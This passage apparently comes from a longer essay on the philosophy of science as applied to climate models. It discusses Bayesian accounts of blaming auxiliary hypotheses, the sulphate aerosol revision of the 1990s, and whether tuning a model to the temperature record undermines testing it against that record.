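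If the scientist had been surer of the forcings and started a at 0.95, the same miss would have lowered h to 0.57. Knowing the forcings well makes a projection a more severe test of the model. The result also depends on how probable the miss is under the rival hypotheses, as it did for Dorling. Say a starts at 0.60 again, but the miss is a two-year dip that has a probability of only 0.05 if the response is wrong and the forcings are right. Then h stays at 0.90 and a falls to 0.13.

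### What a later measurement can restore

With the original numbers, measuring the forcings properly would change the probability of h. If the assumed forcings turn out to have been right, only the first and third rows of the table remain, and the probability of h drops to 0.027 / 0.057, or 0.47. If they turn out to have been wrong, only the second and fourth rows remain, and it returns to 0.180 / 0.200, or 0.90.

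h is now back at its starting value. Once the scientist knows that the forcings were wrong, the miss was equally probable whether or not the model's response was right, so the failed test no longer bears on the response. A modeller who correctly blamed the forcings has removed a reason to doubt the model, but it would be a mistake to count the explained miss as a success, because it is not evidence for the model.

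A new test could still increase confidence in the model. If the measurements show how large the forcing error was, modellers can rerun the model with corrected forcings and compare the result with the observed temperature. That comparison could raise h above 0.90 or lower it.

A missed prediction can also support a theory when the theory's rivals do worse. Dorling's example is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The predicted effect appeared, but its size differed from the prediction by a factor of two, and nobody could say why. Physicists still took the result as strong support, because without such currents there was hardly any reason to expect the effect. Similarly, if the world warmed by two-thirds of the projected amount, that would be evidence against the claim that the model's response is about right, but it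 could still be evidence for the broader claim that greenhouse gases warm the climate, if the rival claim were that they have almost no effect.

### Strevens's formula

In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a simpler way to divide the blame. He assumed that the data affect h only by refuting the combination of h and a. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, gives the resulting formula:

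P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

The core hypothesis always loses some probability. It loses less when its own prior is high and more when the auxiliary's prior is high. With priors of 0.90 for the core hypothesis (h) and 0.60 for the auxiliary (a), the formula lowers h to 0.78, close to the 0.81 in the worked example. If a starts at 0.95, the formula lowers h to 0.31, compared with 0.57 in the worked example. The results differ because the formula treats a miss as impossible when both hypotheses are true, while the worked example allows for a miss by chance. Since the climate fluctuates naturally, the formula lowers the model's probability too much.

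Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied to Strevens in 2005 that his simplifying assumption was far stronger than it appeared and oversimplified Duhem's problem. In the moon example, for instance, Strevens's formula with Dorling's priors would lower the probability of Newton's theory to 0.78 instead of 0.897, because it ignores how poorly the rival theories explained the same observation. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two treatments and also favors Dorling's.

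Gershman, a psychologist, instead used the formula to explain why people keep their beliefs despite contrary evidence. He argued that they need not be reasoning badly, because someone with a strong prior belief and other assumptions to blame can follow the rules of probability and still hardly change their mind. On this analysis, "ad hoc" is only a label for hypotheses with a low prior and a high likelihood, and good ones differ from bad ones only in those two numbers. This is close to Hunt's view that science could do without the term. Gershman did not try to show that the Bayesian analysis is the right standard for science, and he accepted that the same reasoning can sustain preposterous beliefs.

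He also pointed out that the formula assumes the observed data were certain if h is true and a is false. This holds only if every alternative to a that the scientist takes seriously fits the data. Saying only that the forcings were wrong does not meet that condition, because they could have been wrong in the opposite direction, or by too little to matter. To meet it, someone has to choose a specific forcing error of the right size to fit the data.

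### The price of an adjustable size

Suppose a hypothesis M says that some omitted influence changed the temperature by an amount s, without fixing s. Its likelihood is then an average over all the sizes that M allowed beforehand, each weighted by its prior probability. *Bayes' Razor* (2011) gives the general formula, which for a single adjustable quantity is:

P(d | M) = ∫ P(d | s, M) × P(s | M) ds

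Another invented example shows the effect of the averaging. A projection turns out to be 0.13 °C too warm, and the standard error of this miss is 0.03 °C. The example ignores internal variability for now. One modeller proposes an adjustment that could have had any value from −0.5 to 0.5 °C with equal probability. Another has measured a layer of particles and calculated from the measurements, without using the miss, that the particles should have cooled the world by 0.12 °C, with an uncertainty of 0.04 °C.

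The first modeller has spread a total probability of 1 evenly over a range 1 °C wide, so the average likelihood is 1.0 per °C. (Temperature varies continuously, so these likelihoods are densities and can exceed 1.) For the second modeller, the two uncertainties combine to √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 °C. The miss lies only 0.01 °C from the predicted value, and the usual bell curve gives:

P(d | M) = 1 / (0.05 × √(2π)) × exp(−0.01² / (2 × 0.05²)) ≈ 7.8 per °C

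The miss therefore favours the measured particles over the free adjustment by nearly eight to one. Both hypotheses can fit the miss perfectly if s is set to 0.13 °C, where each has a likelihood of about 13.3 per °C. The free adjustment is less well supported because it assigned most of its probability to sizes that did not occur.

The second modeller also took a risk, because the free adjustment would have had the higher likelihood if the miss had been smaller than about 0.02 °C or larger than about 0.22 °C.

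In the 1920s, some theorists still hoped to explain Mercury's orbital motion by altering Newton's law so that gravity weakened with distance slightly faster than the inverse square. They could choose the alteration to match whatever motion astronomers reported. General relativity, which had nothing to adjust, predicted that the orbit would turn by an extra 43 seconds of arc or so per century. The measured value was 41.6, give or take 2.0.

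The Bayesian calculation penalises theories with adjustable quantities, but it does not reward simplicity as such. In an exchange reproduced in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), MacKay rejected any arbitrary bias towards simple models and said that the penalty follows from honest Bayesian modelling whether the modeller wants it or not. It therefore does not depend on aesthetics, although MacKay (2003) notes in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* that people often defend simplicity on those grounds. The penalty puts a number on Schindler's demand for a reason to believe one value rather than another.

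The penalty depends on the range of sizes allowed, which people can dispute. If the first modeller had allowed anything from −5 to 5 °C, the likelihood would have been 0.1 instead of 1.0. If the modeller had seen the miss and then allowed only values from 0.10 to 0.16 °C, the likelihood would have been about 11, higher than for the measured particles. The comparison is fair only if the range has some justification apart from the miss. The range allowed for the forcing errors that scientists later proposed to explain the slow warming of 1998 to 2012 needs the same kind of justification.

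When internal variability is left out, even an arbitrary adjustment can be better than none, because without one a miss of 0.13 °C is more than four standard errors from zero and has a likelihood of only about 0.001 per °C. Including internal variability, with a typical size of 0.10 °C, changes the likelihoods to 1.8 for no adjustment, 1.0 for the free adjustment and 3.6 for the measured particles. The free adjustment is now the worst of the three, because chance alone explains the miss better than an unspecified influence does. The particles still explain it better than chance, but only by two to one.

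### Where do the priors come from?

Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks the Bayesian treatment restates Duhem's problem without solving it. She calls Dorling's calculation a homework problem in which the task is to find prior probabilities that yield the verdict scientists reached. Swapping the numbers assigned to the theory and the auxiliary assumption shifts the blame from one to the other.

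In the worked example, the scientist gave the model's response (h) a prior of 0.90 and the forcings (a) a prior of 0.60, and ended with a at 0.22. A sceptic who trusted the forcings equally but gave the model's response a prior of only 0.50 would end with h at 0.32 and a at 0.45. The two reach different conclusions about the forcings only because they started with different views of the model. Mayo objects to this, and argues that scientists should investigate an auxiliary hypothesis separately, whatever they think of the theory.

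Mayo's example is the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers tested Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight. Images from one telescope matched Einstein's prediction, while those from a larger one at the same site matched Newton's, and Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror in the larger telescope. Mayo says nobody cared how strongly Eddington believed in Einstein, and that an analysis of the data pointed to the mirror. Dorling, by contrast, says there was no direct evidence of distortion at the time, but heat was more likely to distort the larger mirror, and the distortion would have moved the star images towards Newton's prediction. Nobody could think of a comparable fault that would have moved the other telescope's images towards Einstein's. Even in Dorling's account, the argument depended on how mirrors behave, not on anyone's faith in relativity.

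Mayo also distinguishes having evidence that an auxiliary is false from merely being unable to rule that out. In the worked example, the forcings end up with a 0.78 probability of being wrong, although nobody has remeasured them. She is right that scientists should not treat this number as a discovery, but they can safely treat it as a reason to remeasure the forcings. According to the calculation, the result would move the probability of h to either 0.90 or 0.47.

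Hartmann (2024) defends Bayesian methods but doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed by Dorling's solution as a reconstruction of history. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that Popper's followers can do as well as Bayesians by asking how well each auxiliary has stood up to tests. Climate scientists can base at least one of the priors on the uncertainty ranges they publish for forcings, but a prior for the model's response is harder to justify.

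### Dependence and missing possibilities

Dorling assumed that the theory and the auxiliary were independent, and thought that defining the auxiliary carefully could usually make them so. In climate modelling, their independence is often doubtful. If modellers tuned a model to past temperatures using the same history of forcings, an error in the forcings may have caused an error in the model's response to them. Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl have examined tuning in Bayesian terms.

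Suppose the forcings (a) have a probability of 0.64 of being right if the response (h) is right, but only 0.24 if it is wrong. The overall priors are still 0.60 for a and 0.90 for h. After the miss, a measurement showing that the forcings were wrong now brings the probability of h to only 0.81. The excuse, though true, is also evidence against a model that was tuned with those forcings.

Hypotheses that nobody has thought of are a harder problem. "The response is wrong" covers every alternative to h, including unknown ones, and the calculation needs the probability of the miss averaged over all of them. According to Mayo, the philosopher Wesley Salmon considered this probability intractable because working it out would require predicting the future of science. Salmon proposed comparing only hypotheses that someone has stated. This avoids the problem, but it can show only that one hypothesis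 is more probable than another, and both may be false. In the worked example, the unknown number is the 0.5 in the third row. Changing it to 0.05 leaves the probability of h at 0.90 after the miss, and changing it to 1 lowers that probability to 0.72.

The list of auxiliaries can be incomplete too. Suppose someone points out that the temperature record may be faulty, and gives a prior probability of 0.80 that it is sound. If the miss again has a probability of 0.05 when everything is right and 0.5 otherwise, then after the miss the probability that the forcings were right is 0.35 instead of 0.22. The forcings had received part of the blame only because the scientist had not considered a faulty record. Bayes's theorem cannot add a possibility that the scientist left out. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) distinguishes learning within a Bayesian model from checking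 the model to discard or expand it, and adding the possibility of a faulty record is part of the checking.

The extra auxiliary also reduces the effect on the core claim, whose probability now falls only to 0.84. If a climate model's inputs are doubtful enough, neither a failed nor a successful projection changes the model's probability much. For example, if the forcings had only a 0.10 prior probability of being right, a miss would lower the probability of h from 0.90 to 0.89, and a success would raise it only to 0.91.

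## Sulphate aerosols: a known cause of uncertain size

In the early 1990s, climate models that included only greenhouse gases produced more warming than thermometers had recorded. Modellers attributed much of the difference to sulphate aerosols, particles that form in the air from the sulphur dioxide released by burning coal and oil and smelting metal ores. This was the first large case of a forcing that climate models had omitted. Scientists had good evidence from outside the temperature record that the particles existed and reflected sunlight, but they knew much less about how strongly the particles cooled the planet.

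### Less warming than expected

The IPCC's first assessment already described the problem. In its chapter *Detection of the Greenhouse Effect in the Observations*, Wigley and Barnett (1990) compared the observed warming of 0.3 to 0.6 °C in about a century with the warming greenhouse gases should have caused. Nobody had yet run a full climate model with the known history of greenhouse gases, so they used a much simpler model of heat mixing into the ocean. If greenhouse gases were the only influence, the observed warming implied a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) of 1 to 2 °C, compared with the accepted range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

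Wigley and Barnett did not conclude that the sensitivity was low. They estimated that internal variability alone could produce a trend of up to 0.3 °C in a century, which might have hidden some of the warming. Other influences might also have hidden some, and Wigley and Barnett listed clouds brightened by sulphate among those that clearly cool the climate. If the other influences had cooled the climate overall, the true sensitivity could be above 4 °C.

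Larger models soon had the same difficulty. In one Hadley Centre model, with a sensitivity of 5.2 °C, the increase in greenhouse gases since 1900 eventually caused 2.3 °C of warming. This was far more than the observed warming, even after allowing for the ocean's slow response. According to *Scientists claim that sulphate aerosols reduce global warming*, an article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, earlier IPCC work implied that greenhouse gases should have warmed the world by 0.6 to 1.3 °C. The timing was also wrong, because global temperature was flat or falling from about 1940 to 1970 while greenhouse gases kept increasing.

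### What scientists already knew about particles

Sulphate particles cool the climate in two main ways. They scatter some sunlight back to space, and they act as seeds on which cloud droplets form. With more seeds, the same amount of water forms more but smaller droplets, so the cloud reflects more sunlight. Smaller droplets may also turn into rain more slowly, which would make the cloud last longer.

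Scientists had studied the cooling effect of aerosols for decades by 1990. Charlson, Schwartz and colleagues (1992), in *Climate Forcing by Anthropogenic Aerosols*, trace the idea that particles cool the climate by scattering sunlight to a 1929 paper by Anders Ångström. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that quadrupling the particles in the air could cool the surface by as much as 3.5 °C. Bert Bolin and Charlson linked sulphate from pollution to climate in 1976, and in the same decade Sean Twomey worked out how particles affect clouds. In *The Warming Papers* (2011), David Archer and Raymond Pierrehumbert call this research the kernel of truth in the popular story that scientists of the 1970s predicted global cooling. Researchers soon realised that greenhouse gases were the stronger influence.

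Charlson and colleagues give a plausible explanation for why modellers left the particles out. Most climate researchers had treated aerosols as a natural background that stayed the same from year to year. Atmospheric chemists knew that sulphur dioxide turned into particles, but they were mainly studying acid rain and other local damage. Researchers who calculated the optical effects did not consider the chemistry. Each group had part of the explanation before anyone needed it to account for the missing warming.

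### An estimate made without the temperature record

Charlson and colleagues combined the parts into an estimate of the forcing. They started from emissions of about 90 million tonnes of sulphur a year, and assumed that 40 percent of it became sulphate and that the sulphate stayed in the air for about a week. Averaged over the globe, this puts about 4.6 milligrams of sulphate above each square metre. Measurements showed that a gram of sulphate scatters as much light as an object of about 5 square metres would intercept, and 1.7 times as much in moist air. Multiplying these gives the optical depth, δ:

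δ = 5 × 1.7 × 0.0046 ≈ 0.04

The particles therefore scatter about 4 percent of a vertical beam of sunlight. The forcing follows from:

ΔF = −½ × S₀ × T² × (1 − C) × (1 − R)² × β × δ

S₀ is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, 1,370 watts per square metre. T is the fraction that passes through the air above the particles (0.76), C is the fraction of the sky covered by cloud (0.6), R is the fraction of light the surface reflects (0.15), and β is the fraction of scattered light that goes upwards (0.29). The result is −1.3 watts per square metre. Charlson and colleagues described it as roughly −1, uncertain by a factor of two. The least certain inputs were the share of sulphur that becomes sulphate and how long the sulphate stays in the air, each uncertain by 50 percent.

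For clouds, they assumed that pollution had increased the number of droplets by 15 percent worldwide, based on the extra sulphate at remote places in the northern hemisphere compared with the southern. Applying this increase to low clouds over the ocean gave about another −1 watt per square metre, but the 15 percent was uncertain by at least a factor of two. Their overall estimate was −1 to −2 watts per square metre, compared with 2 to 2.5 from greenhouse gases.

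This calculation does not use global temperature, so nobody could have chosen the answer by working backwards from the missing warming. But Kiehl and Briegleb (1993) used the same general approach and got a very different number, only −0.3 watts per square metre for scattering by sulphate from human activity.

### Adding sulphate to a full model

John Mitchell and colleagues at the UK Met Office's Hadley Centre were the first to simulate the past century with sulphate in a full model of the atmosphere and ocean. In *Climate response to increasing levels of greenhouse gases and sulphate aerosols* (1995), they compared a run that had only greenhouse gases with one that also included sulphate's scattering of sunlight, but not its effect on clouds. Adding sulphate brought the simulation much closer to the observed global temperature of recent decades and to the large-scale pattern of warming,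 though regional results were mixed. It also lowered the forecast warming from 0.3 °C to 0.2 °C per decade.

The IPCC's second assessment, in 1995, drew on such comparisons when it concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on climate. A better match to the global temperature curve alone would have been weak support, since almost any cooling influence that grew after 1940 would have improved it. The pattern comparisons were more informative because sulphate should have cooled some places much more than others.

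When researchers included sulphate aerosol forcing in a fit to the global record, the fit improved, but the implied climate sensitivity went from below the accepted range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C to well above it. This counts against the suspicion that aerosols were introduced to protect that range.

### Consequences beyond the global average

Greenhouse gases stay in the air long enough to spread around the world, but sulphate falls or washes out within days. More than 90 percent of industrial sulphur dioxide came from the northern hemisphere, so most of the cooling should have been there, over and downwind of industrial regions. It should also have been strongest in daytime and in summer, when there is more sunlight to reflect. A weaker response to greenhouse gases would not have produced this combination.

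Some of the evidence was available before anyone added sulphate to a full model. Charlson and colleagues report that sulphate in northern glacier ice had increased over the previous century, closely following emissions. Satellites had detected plumes of particles extending from industrial regions over the ocean, as well as brighter clouds in polluted air. Clouds were also brighter where ship exhaust had added particles. These observations established that the particles existed and could affect clouds, but not how much they had changed clouds worldwide.

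Although their global figure was small, Kiehl and Briegleb found that sulphate completely cancelled the greenhouse forcing over the eastern United States and central Europe in summer. The IPCC's *The Regional Impacts of Climate Change* describes experiments that assumed further growth in emissions and gave a negative total forcing over southern Asia, with muted warming or even small areas of cooling. But a forcing in one place does not cause a matching temperature change there, because winds carry heat away. This is one reason the local comparisons in Mitchell's study were less convincing than the large-scale ones.

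Researchers tested the patterns more formally with a method called fingerprinting. They write the observed change as:

observed change = a × greenhouse pattern + b × aerosol pattern + internal variability

The model supplies the two patterns in space and time, and the researchers choose the factors a and b that best fit the observations. According to the IPCC's fourth assessment (2007), an error in the size of a forcing should therefore not affect whether researchers detect its influence, as long as the large-scale pattern is right. A study by Simon Tett and colleagues at the Met Office found that sulphate had offset greenhouse warming until the mid-1970s (edie, *Global warming caused by man, report shows*).

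Stott and colleagues later repeated the exercise with a newer Hadley Centre model that calculated the sulphur chemistry and its effects on clouds. They also added soot and changes in land use, which critics had faulted earlier studies for leaving out. The human influence was still significant, and the additions made little difference to global temperature. This suggests that the sulphate result did not depend on a convenient choice of forcings, since adding more could easily have changed it.

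The sulphate hypothesis also implied that cleaner air would let more sunlight through. Martin Wild and colleagues (2005) found in *From Dimming to Brightening* that sunlight at many measuring stations decreased until the 1980s and then increased, most clearly in places such as Europe that had cut their pollution. Changes in cloud cover also affect these measurements, so the measurements do not isolate the effect of the particles. Still, the expected recovery came after scientists had identified the cause.

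Cleaner air should also speed up warming. Carbon Brief's *How human-caused aerosols are 'masking' global warming* estimates that cuts in aerosols, including those from ships, contributed about 0.14 °C of the roughly 0.5 °C of warming since 2007. The calculation already assumes a strength for aerosol cooling, so the estimate illustrates the hypothesis but does not independently test it.

### A cause that could absorb other errors

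The most serious criticism is that, although sulphate cools the climate, scientists knew the size of the effect so poorly that modellers could use it to cover up a model's wrong response to greenhouse gases.

The numbers of the early 1990s show how easy this was. Take an observed warming of 0.45 °C, a greenhouse forcing of 2.25 watts per square metre and the value then used for a doubling of carbon dioxide, 4.4. Rearranging the formula for transient warming gives the aerosol forcing needed to match the record:

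aerosol forcing = 0.45 × 4.4 / TCR − 2.25

A transient climate response (TCR) of 1.2 °C requires an aerosol forcing of −0.6 watts per square metre, a TCR of 1.8 °C requires about −1.15, and a TCR of 2.4 °C requires about −1.4. All three forcings lie between Kiehl and Briegleb's −0.3 and the −2 at the far end of Charlson and colleagues' range. One model could therefore respond twice as strongly as another and still match past temperatures with a defensible amount of sulphate. The fourth assessment adds that earlier calculations of forcing from emissions and physics could not rule out a negative total, in which aerosols outweigh greenhouse gases.

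*Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) compared a wide range of models that had simulated the twentieth century. The total forcing from human activities differed between them by a factor of two, and the more sensitive models tended to have smaller forcing. Much of the difference came from aerosols, whose forcing varied threefold. The models produced similar warming partly because their differences in sensitivity and forcing offset each other, so their agreement with the temperature record was weaker evidence about their sensitivity than it seemed.

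*Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?* (Knutti 2008) found the same tendency in the next set of models, CMIP3. The correlation between sensitivity and total forcing was fairly weak, at about −0.5. When Knutti imposed a correlation of that strength on a large ensemble from a simpler model, the spread of simulated temperatures narrowed by only about 20 percent. Compensation therefore explained only part of the agreement.

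Knutti's other, more troubling finding is that only 7 of the 23 models included the way aerosols brighten clouds, and only 5 included the way they make clouds last longer. Most of the models matched the observed warming while leaving out what may be the larger part of aerosol cooling. Knutti used the simpler model to test the effect of including it. Reducing the total forcing by 0.5 watts per square metre was enough to spoil the match, and reducing it by 1 cut the simulated twentieth-century warming to about half the observed amount. To restore the match after the smaller reduction, the average sensitivity would have to rise by at least 2 °C, to 5.2 °C.

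Knutti thought the most likely explanation was that aerosols cool the climate less than most aerosol models suggested. That may well be right, but Knutti inferred the forcing from the temperature record, and a forcing estimated this way cannot count as independent support for a model that matches the same record. Knutti did not accuse modellers of deliberately fixing the result. Nobody can reconstruct every decision behind each model, and a team that knows the observed warming may be more inclined to keep inputs that reproduce it.

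### Do newer models still compensate?

The pattern largely disappeared in later generations of models. *Evaluating adjusted forcing and model spread* (Forster, Andrews and colleagues, 2013), a study of the CMIP5 models, found no significant relationship between a model's sensitivity and its forcing. Some models had a large forcing and warmed more than the world had, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every team adjusted its aerosols to match past warming. *Effective radiative forcing and adjustments in CMIP6 models* (Smith, Kramer and colleagues, 2020) likewise found little evidence of systematic compensation. Eco-Business' *How human-caused aerosols are 'masking' global warming* still says that more sensitive models generally have stronger aerosol cooling, but this describes the older models better than the newer ones.

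A single model can still have this problem. Winton and colleagues (2020) examined CM4.0, a model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in the United States, and judged it most likely too sensitive to human influence. Before recent decades, an excessive response to aerosols and land use had offset this excessive sensitivity. The offset could not last once aerosols stopped increasing while greenhouse gases kept rising. The error was therefore visible in how the warming unfolded over time, although it had not been visible in the total warming.

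The size of the forcing remains uncertain. In the IPCC's 2021 assessment, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues put the forcing from all human-made aerosols at −1.1 watts per square metre in 2019 compared with 1750, with a very likely range of −1.7 to −0.4. About four-fifths of it comes from the aerosols' effects on clouds. With a transient climate response of 1.8 °C, aerosols would be offsetting about 0.5 °C of warming, with a range of 0.2 to 0.8 °C. This cooling effect is now weakening. In their 2026 indicators, Forster and colleagues name both the weakening and record greenhouse gas emissions as causes of the current rate of human-induced warming, 0.27 °C per decade.

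### The cause and its size under each account

The sulphate revision can mean the claim that sulphate cooled the climate and modellers had left it out, or the claim that the forcing had the particular value someone entered in a model. Whether the revision was ad hoc depends on which claim is meant.

| Account | Sulphate cooled the climate | The forcing had the value entered |
|---|---|---|
| Popper: new testable consequences | Yes, in where and when the cooling occurred | Yes, but measurements could seldom separate one value from another |
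| Zahar, Leplin and Worrall: independent evidence | Yes, from ice, air samples and clouds | Only for a wide range of values |
| Lakatos: a series of revisions that leads to successful predictions | Yes, including more sunlight after pollution fell | Doubtful where errors in forcing and sensitivity cancelled |
| Schindler: good reason to believe it | Yes, from optics and chemistry | Not for one value over its neighbours |
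| Scott: highly probable given everything else | Yes | No |
| Smid: an explanation of how the problem arose | Yes, including why modellers had left sulphate out | Only if the value came from emissions and physics |

No account gives good grounds for calling the first claim ad hoc. The evidence for it was already strong when Mitchell and colleagues ran their model and has grown since.

The second claim is harder to defend. As with the imagined haze, modellers needed to calculate the forcing from the amount of particles and their physics, without using the temperature record. Published model results do not always show whether they did.

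Finding the missing forcing removed a reason to think the models responded too strongly to greenhouse gases. But the improved match was only weak evidence that their response was right, because the amount of sulphate cooling was so uncertain.

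## Adjusting and testing a model on the same temperature record

When a simulation misses the temperature record, modellers can also change the model itself rather than the forcings, often by tuning (or calibrating) its uncertain parameters. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether matching the record is still evidence for a model that was tuned to it. Critics call it double-counting to use the same data for tuning and testing.

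### What modellers adjust

*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) focuses on the parameter values that modellers choose after settling the equations and grid, such as the speed at which ice crystals fall. If the crystals fall faster, the model has less ice cloud, so the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat to space.

Nearly all groups adjust their models to match the balance between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. An error of 1 watt per square metre in this balance typically shifts a model's global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, and observations leave that figure uncertain by several watts. Modellers can therefore correct the temperature by changing the effect of clouds by about 5 percent, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

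In 2014 Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres, and 22 reported adjusting parameters in this way. Seventy percent called the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere a decisive target, and 26 percent said the same of global average temperature. The centres most often adjusted the formulas for clouds and convection. In 2012 Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg published an unusually open account of their tuning, with a diagram of the eight cloud parameters they used. In a passage quoted in Science of Doom's *models on and off the catwalk part four* (2014), they said that tuning balances the energy budget by adjusting a deficient representation of clouds, but does not necessarily improve that representation.

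Tuning the energy balance sets how warm the simulated planet is, but not how much it warms when greenhouse gases increase. Tuning to the warming itself is more contentious. In the 2014 survey, 35 percent of centres rated twentieth-century warming as a very important or decisive target, while 30 percent would not consider it at all during development. In *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six US modeling centers*, Schmidt, Bader and colleagues (2017) also found significant differences in whether centres explicitly used the historical record. According to RealClimate, many groups leave past trends out of their tuning so that they can test their models against them. But the same article quotes the climate scientist Isaac Held as saying, "It's fair to say all models have tuned it."

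Both may be right, because a team can use the record without adjusting a parameter to fit it. Hourdin and colleagues mention teams that stop changing a sensitive parameter once the warming looks right, or that leave out a process, such as the effect of aerosols on clouds, because the match is good without it. Mauritsen's group made a similar point in 2012, in a passage that Curry (2016) quotes in *Climate modelers open up their black boxes to scrutiny*. The group wrote that a model that failed to reproduce the warming would probably never be published, so reproducing it was no longer useful as a measure of quality.

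### From hand tuning to automated calibration

Most of the tuning in those surveys was trial and error by experienced developers. Researchers have since moved towards methods that search many settings at once, often using an emulator, a fast statistical imitation of the model, to save computer time. *Semi-automatic tuning of coupled climate models with multiple intrinsic timescales* (Lguensat, Deshayes and colleagues, 2022) tested history matching on a toy model. This method rules out settings that give unacceptable results instead of searching for a single best one. The paper calls it semi-automatic because an expert still has to make important choices. *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model* (2025) reports first tuning the German model ICON by hand, using about 300 simulations that varied 13 parameters, then switching to an automatic method because manual tuning used a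 lot of resources and depended on luck.

Automated tuning requires modellers to write down their targets, which makes the tuning easier to inspect, but a good fit can still come from wrong settings. In *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models*, Paul and Proistosescu (2026) ran a model of a single column of air with known settings, treated the output as observations, and tried to recover 31 parameters from it. The best-matching runs reproduced the cloud cover almost exactly, but most of their parameter values were far from the true ones. A Bayesian method that estimates a range of plausible settings came much closer for the most influential parameters, though it assigned high confidence to a wrong value for at least one. Because the same model produced the data, the experiment involved no structural errors. Real models do have structural errors, which tuning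 can hide.

### Lowering a model's climate sensitivity

The best-documented case of tuning to past warming is the Hamburg institute's model MPI-ESM1.2, which *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) describes. The previous version had a climate sensitivity of 3.5 °C and already simulated more warming than had been observed. In 2013 the team corrected several programming errors in the model's atmosphere component, and the sensitivity rose to about 7 °C, so high that the new model was bound to overshoot the observed warming.

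The developers did not want to put the errors back, and they had no plans at the time to add aerosol effects that could have offset the warming, so they decided to lower the sensitivity to about 3 °C. They discussed rejecting any value above 4 °C, and supposed they would also have rejected any value below 2 °C.

Measuring a model's sensitivity normally takes weeks or months, so they used a shortcut. They ran the atmosphere alone for ten years with observed sea temperatures and again with the sea 4 °C warmer. From the two runs they calculated λ, the extra energy the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. They then compared λ with its value in the old version:

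sensitivity ≈ 3.5 °C × λ(old) / λ(new)

In the corrected model λ was about half its old value, which gives 7 °C. Each test ran overnight.

The cause was low cloud over tropical oceans. Nearly all of it lay in the lowest kilometre of air, which dried out as the model warmed, so the cloud disappeared and the ocean absorbed more sunlight. The most effective remedy was to make rising air in shallow clouds mix faster with its surroundings. The team raised the mixing rate tenfold in its first tests. With more mixing, cloud also formed between about 1 and 3 kilometres up, where warming added moisture, and the cloud gained there largely offset the cloud lost below.

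Later changes pushed the sensitivity back up to 4.8 °C. Some of the settings that lowered it again left the Arctic sea ice too thin and tropical land too dry. The developers eventually found a compromise, and *Developments in the MPI-M Earth System Model version 1.2* gives the final sensitivity as 2.77 °C.

The tuned model reproduces the warming since the nineteenth century very well. The observed temperature only occasionally falls outside the range of 100 runs of a sister version with the same atmosphere and sensitivity. The developers aimed for a sensitivity of 3 °C and did not fit the temperature curve directly, so a match was not guaranteed. They chose that value from experience, without carefully working out which sensitivity the record required, and the forcing or the ocean's uptake of heat could still have spoiled the result.

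But the match is not evidence that the true climate sensitivity is near 2.8 °C. The developers had chosen a value near 3 °C in advance and would have kept working if the model had produced 5 °C. They also set no limits on the individual cloud feedbacks, which may be wrong in ways that cancel. Other researchers were finding that mixing in low clouds affects sensitivity, which gave some independent support for increasing the mixing, but not for any particular value.

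Mauritsen and Roeckner had already announced the tuning at a conference, in *Tuning the climate sensitivity of a global model* (2015). Because they disclosed it, other researchers can discount the model's match with the temperature record, which is much harder when a team leaves such decisions out of its publications.

### Can the same data tune a model and support it?

The usual view among climate scientists is that a match with the tuning data gives no support at all. The IPCC's fifth assessment put it this way: "the quantities that are tuned cannot be used in model evaluation." Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, complain that scientists mostly take this for granted. The argument behind it seems to be:

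1. Data support a model only if the model could have failed to match them.
2. A model that modellers have tuned to some data could not have failed to match them.
3. Therefore those data do not support the model.

Worrall accepts this reasoning for a general theory but not for its tuned version. He holds that if scientists already accept a general theory and use data to fill in its details, the data strongly support the detailed version but add no support for the general theory. For the Hamburg model, this would mean that the temperature record supports one mixing rate over another, provided the model's equations are sound, but doesn't support the equations.

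Steele and Werndl reject the second premise. Tuning finds the best fit a model can achieve, and the best fit may still be poor. They compare two simple models of how a quantity y changes with time t:

linear: y = αt + β + random error

quadratic: y = αt² + β + random error

Both models have two adjustable numbers, α and β, which can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4. This gives each model 16 possible settings, so neither is more flexible than the other.

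As an invented example, suppose that y is 3, 5 and 7 at times 1, 2 and 3, that the random error has a typical size of 1, and that all settings were equally probable beforehand. The linear model fits exactly with α = 2 and β = 1. The quadratic model's closest fit is 2, 5 and 10, with both numbers set to 1. Averaging the likelihood over all 16 settings of each model gives a ratio of about 250 to one in favour of the linear model. Assuming that the linear model is right, the data also raise the probability of its best setting from 1/16 to 0.57. A single use of the three data points therefore both tunes the linear model and supports it over the quadratic one.

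Worrall could answer that the first two data points are enough to determine the line, so only the third supports the linear model and nothing is counted twice. Steele and Werndl reply that all three points help determine α and β, and that setting one aside wastes information. They are right that the same data can be used both to adjust and to test a model, because a model with adjustable numbers can still fail to fit. But their example works only because neither model can fit every set of three points. If the quadratic model had a third adjustable number, multiplying t, and all three numbers could take any value, it would fit any three points exactly, so its good fit would not count in its favor.

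### Two cases from climate science

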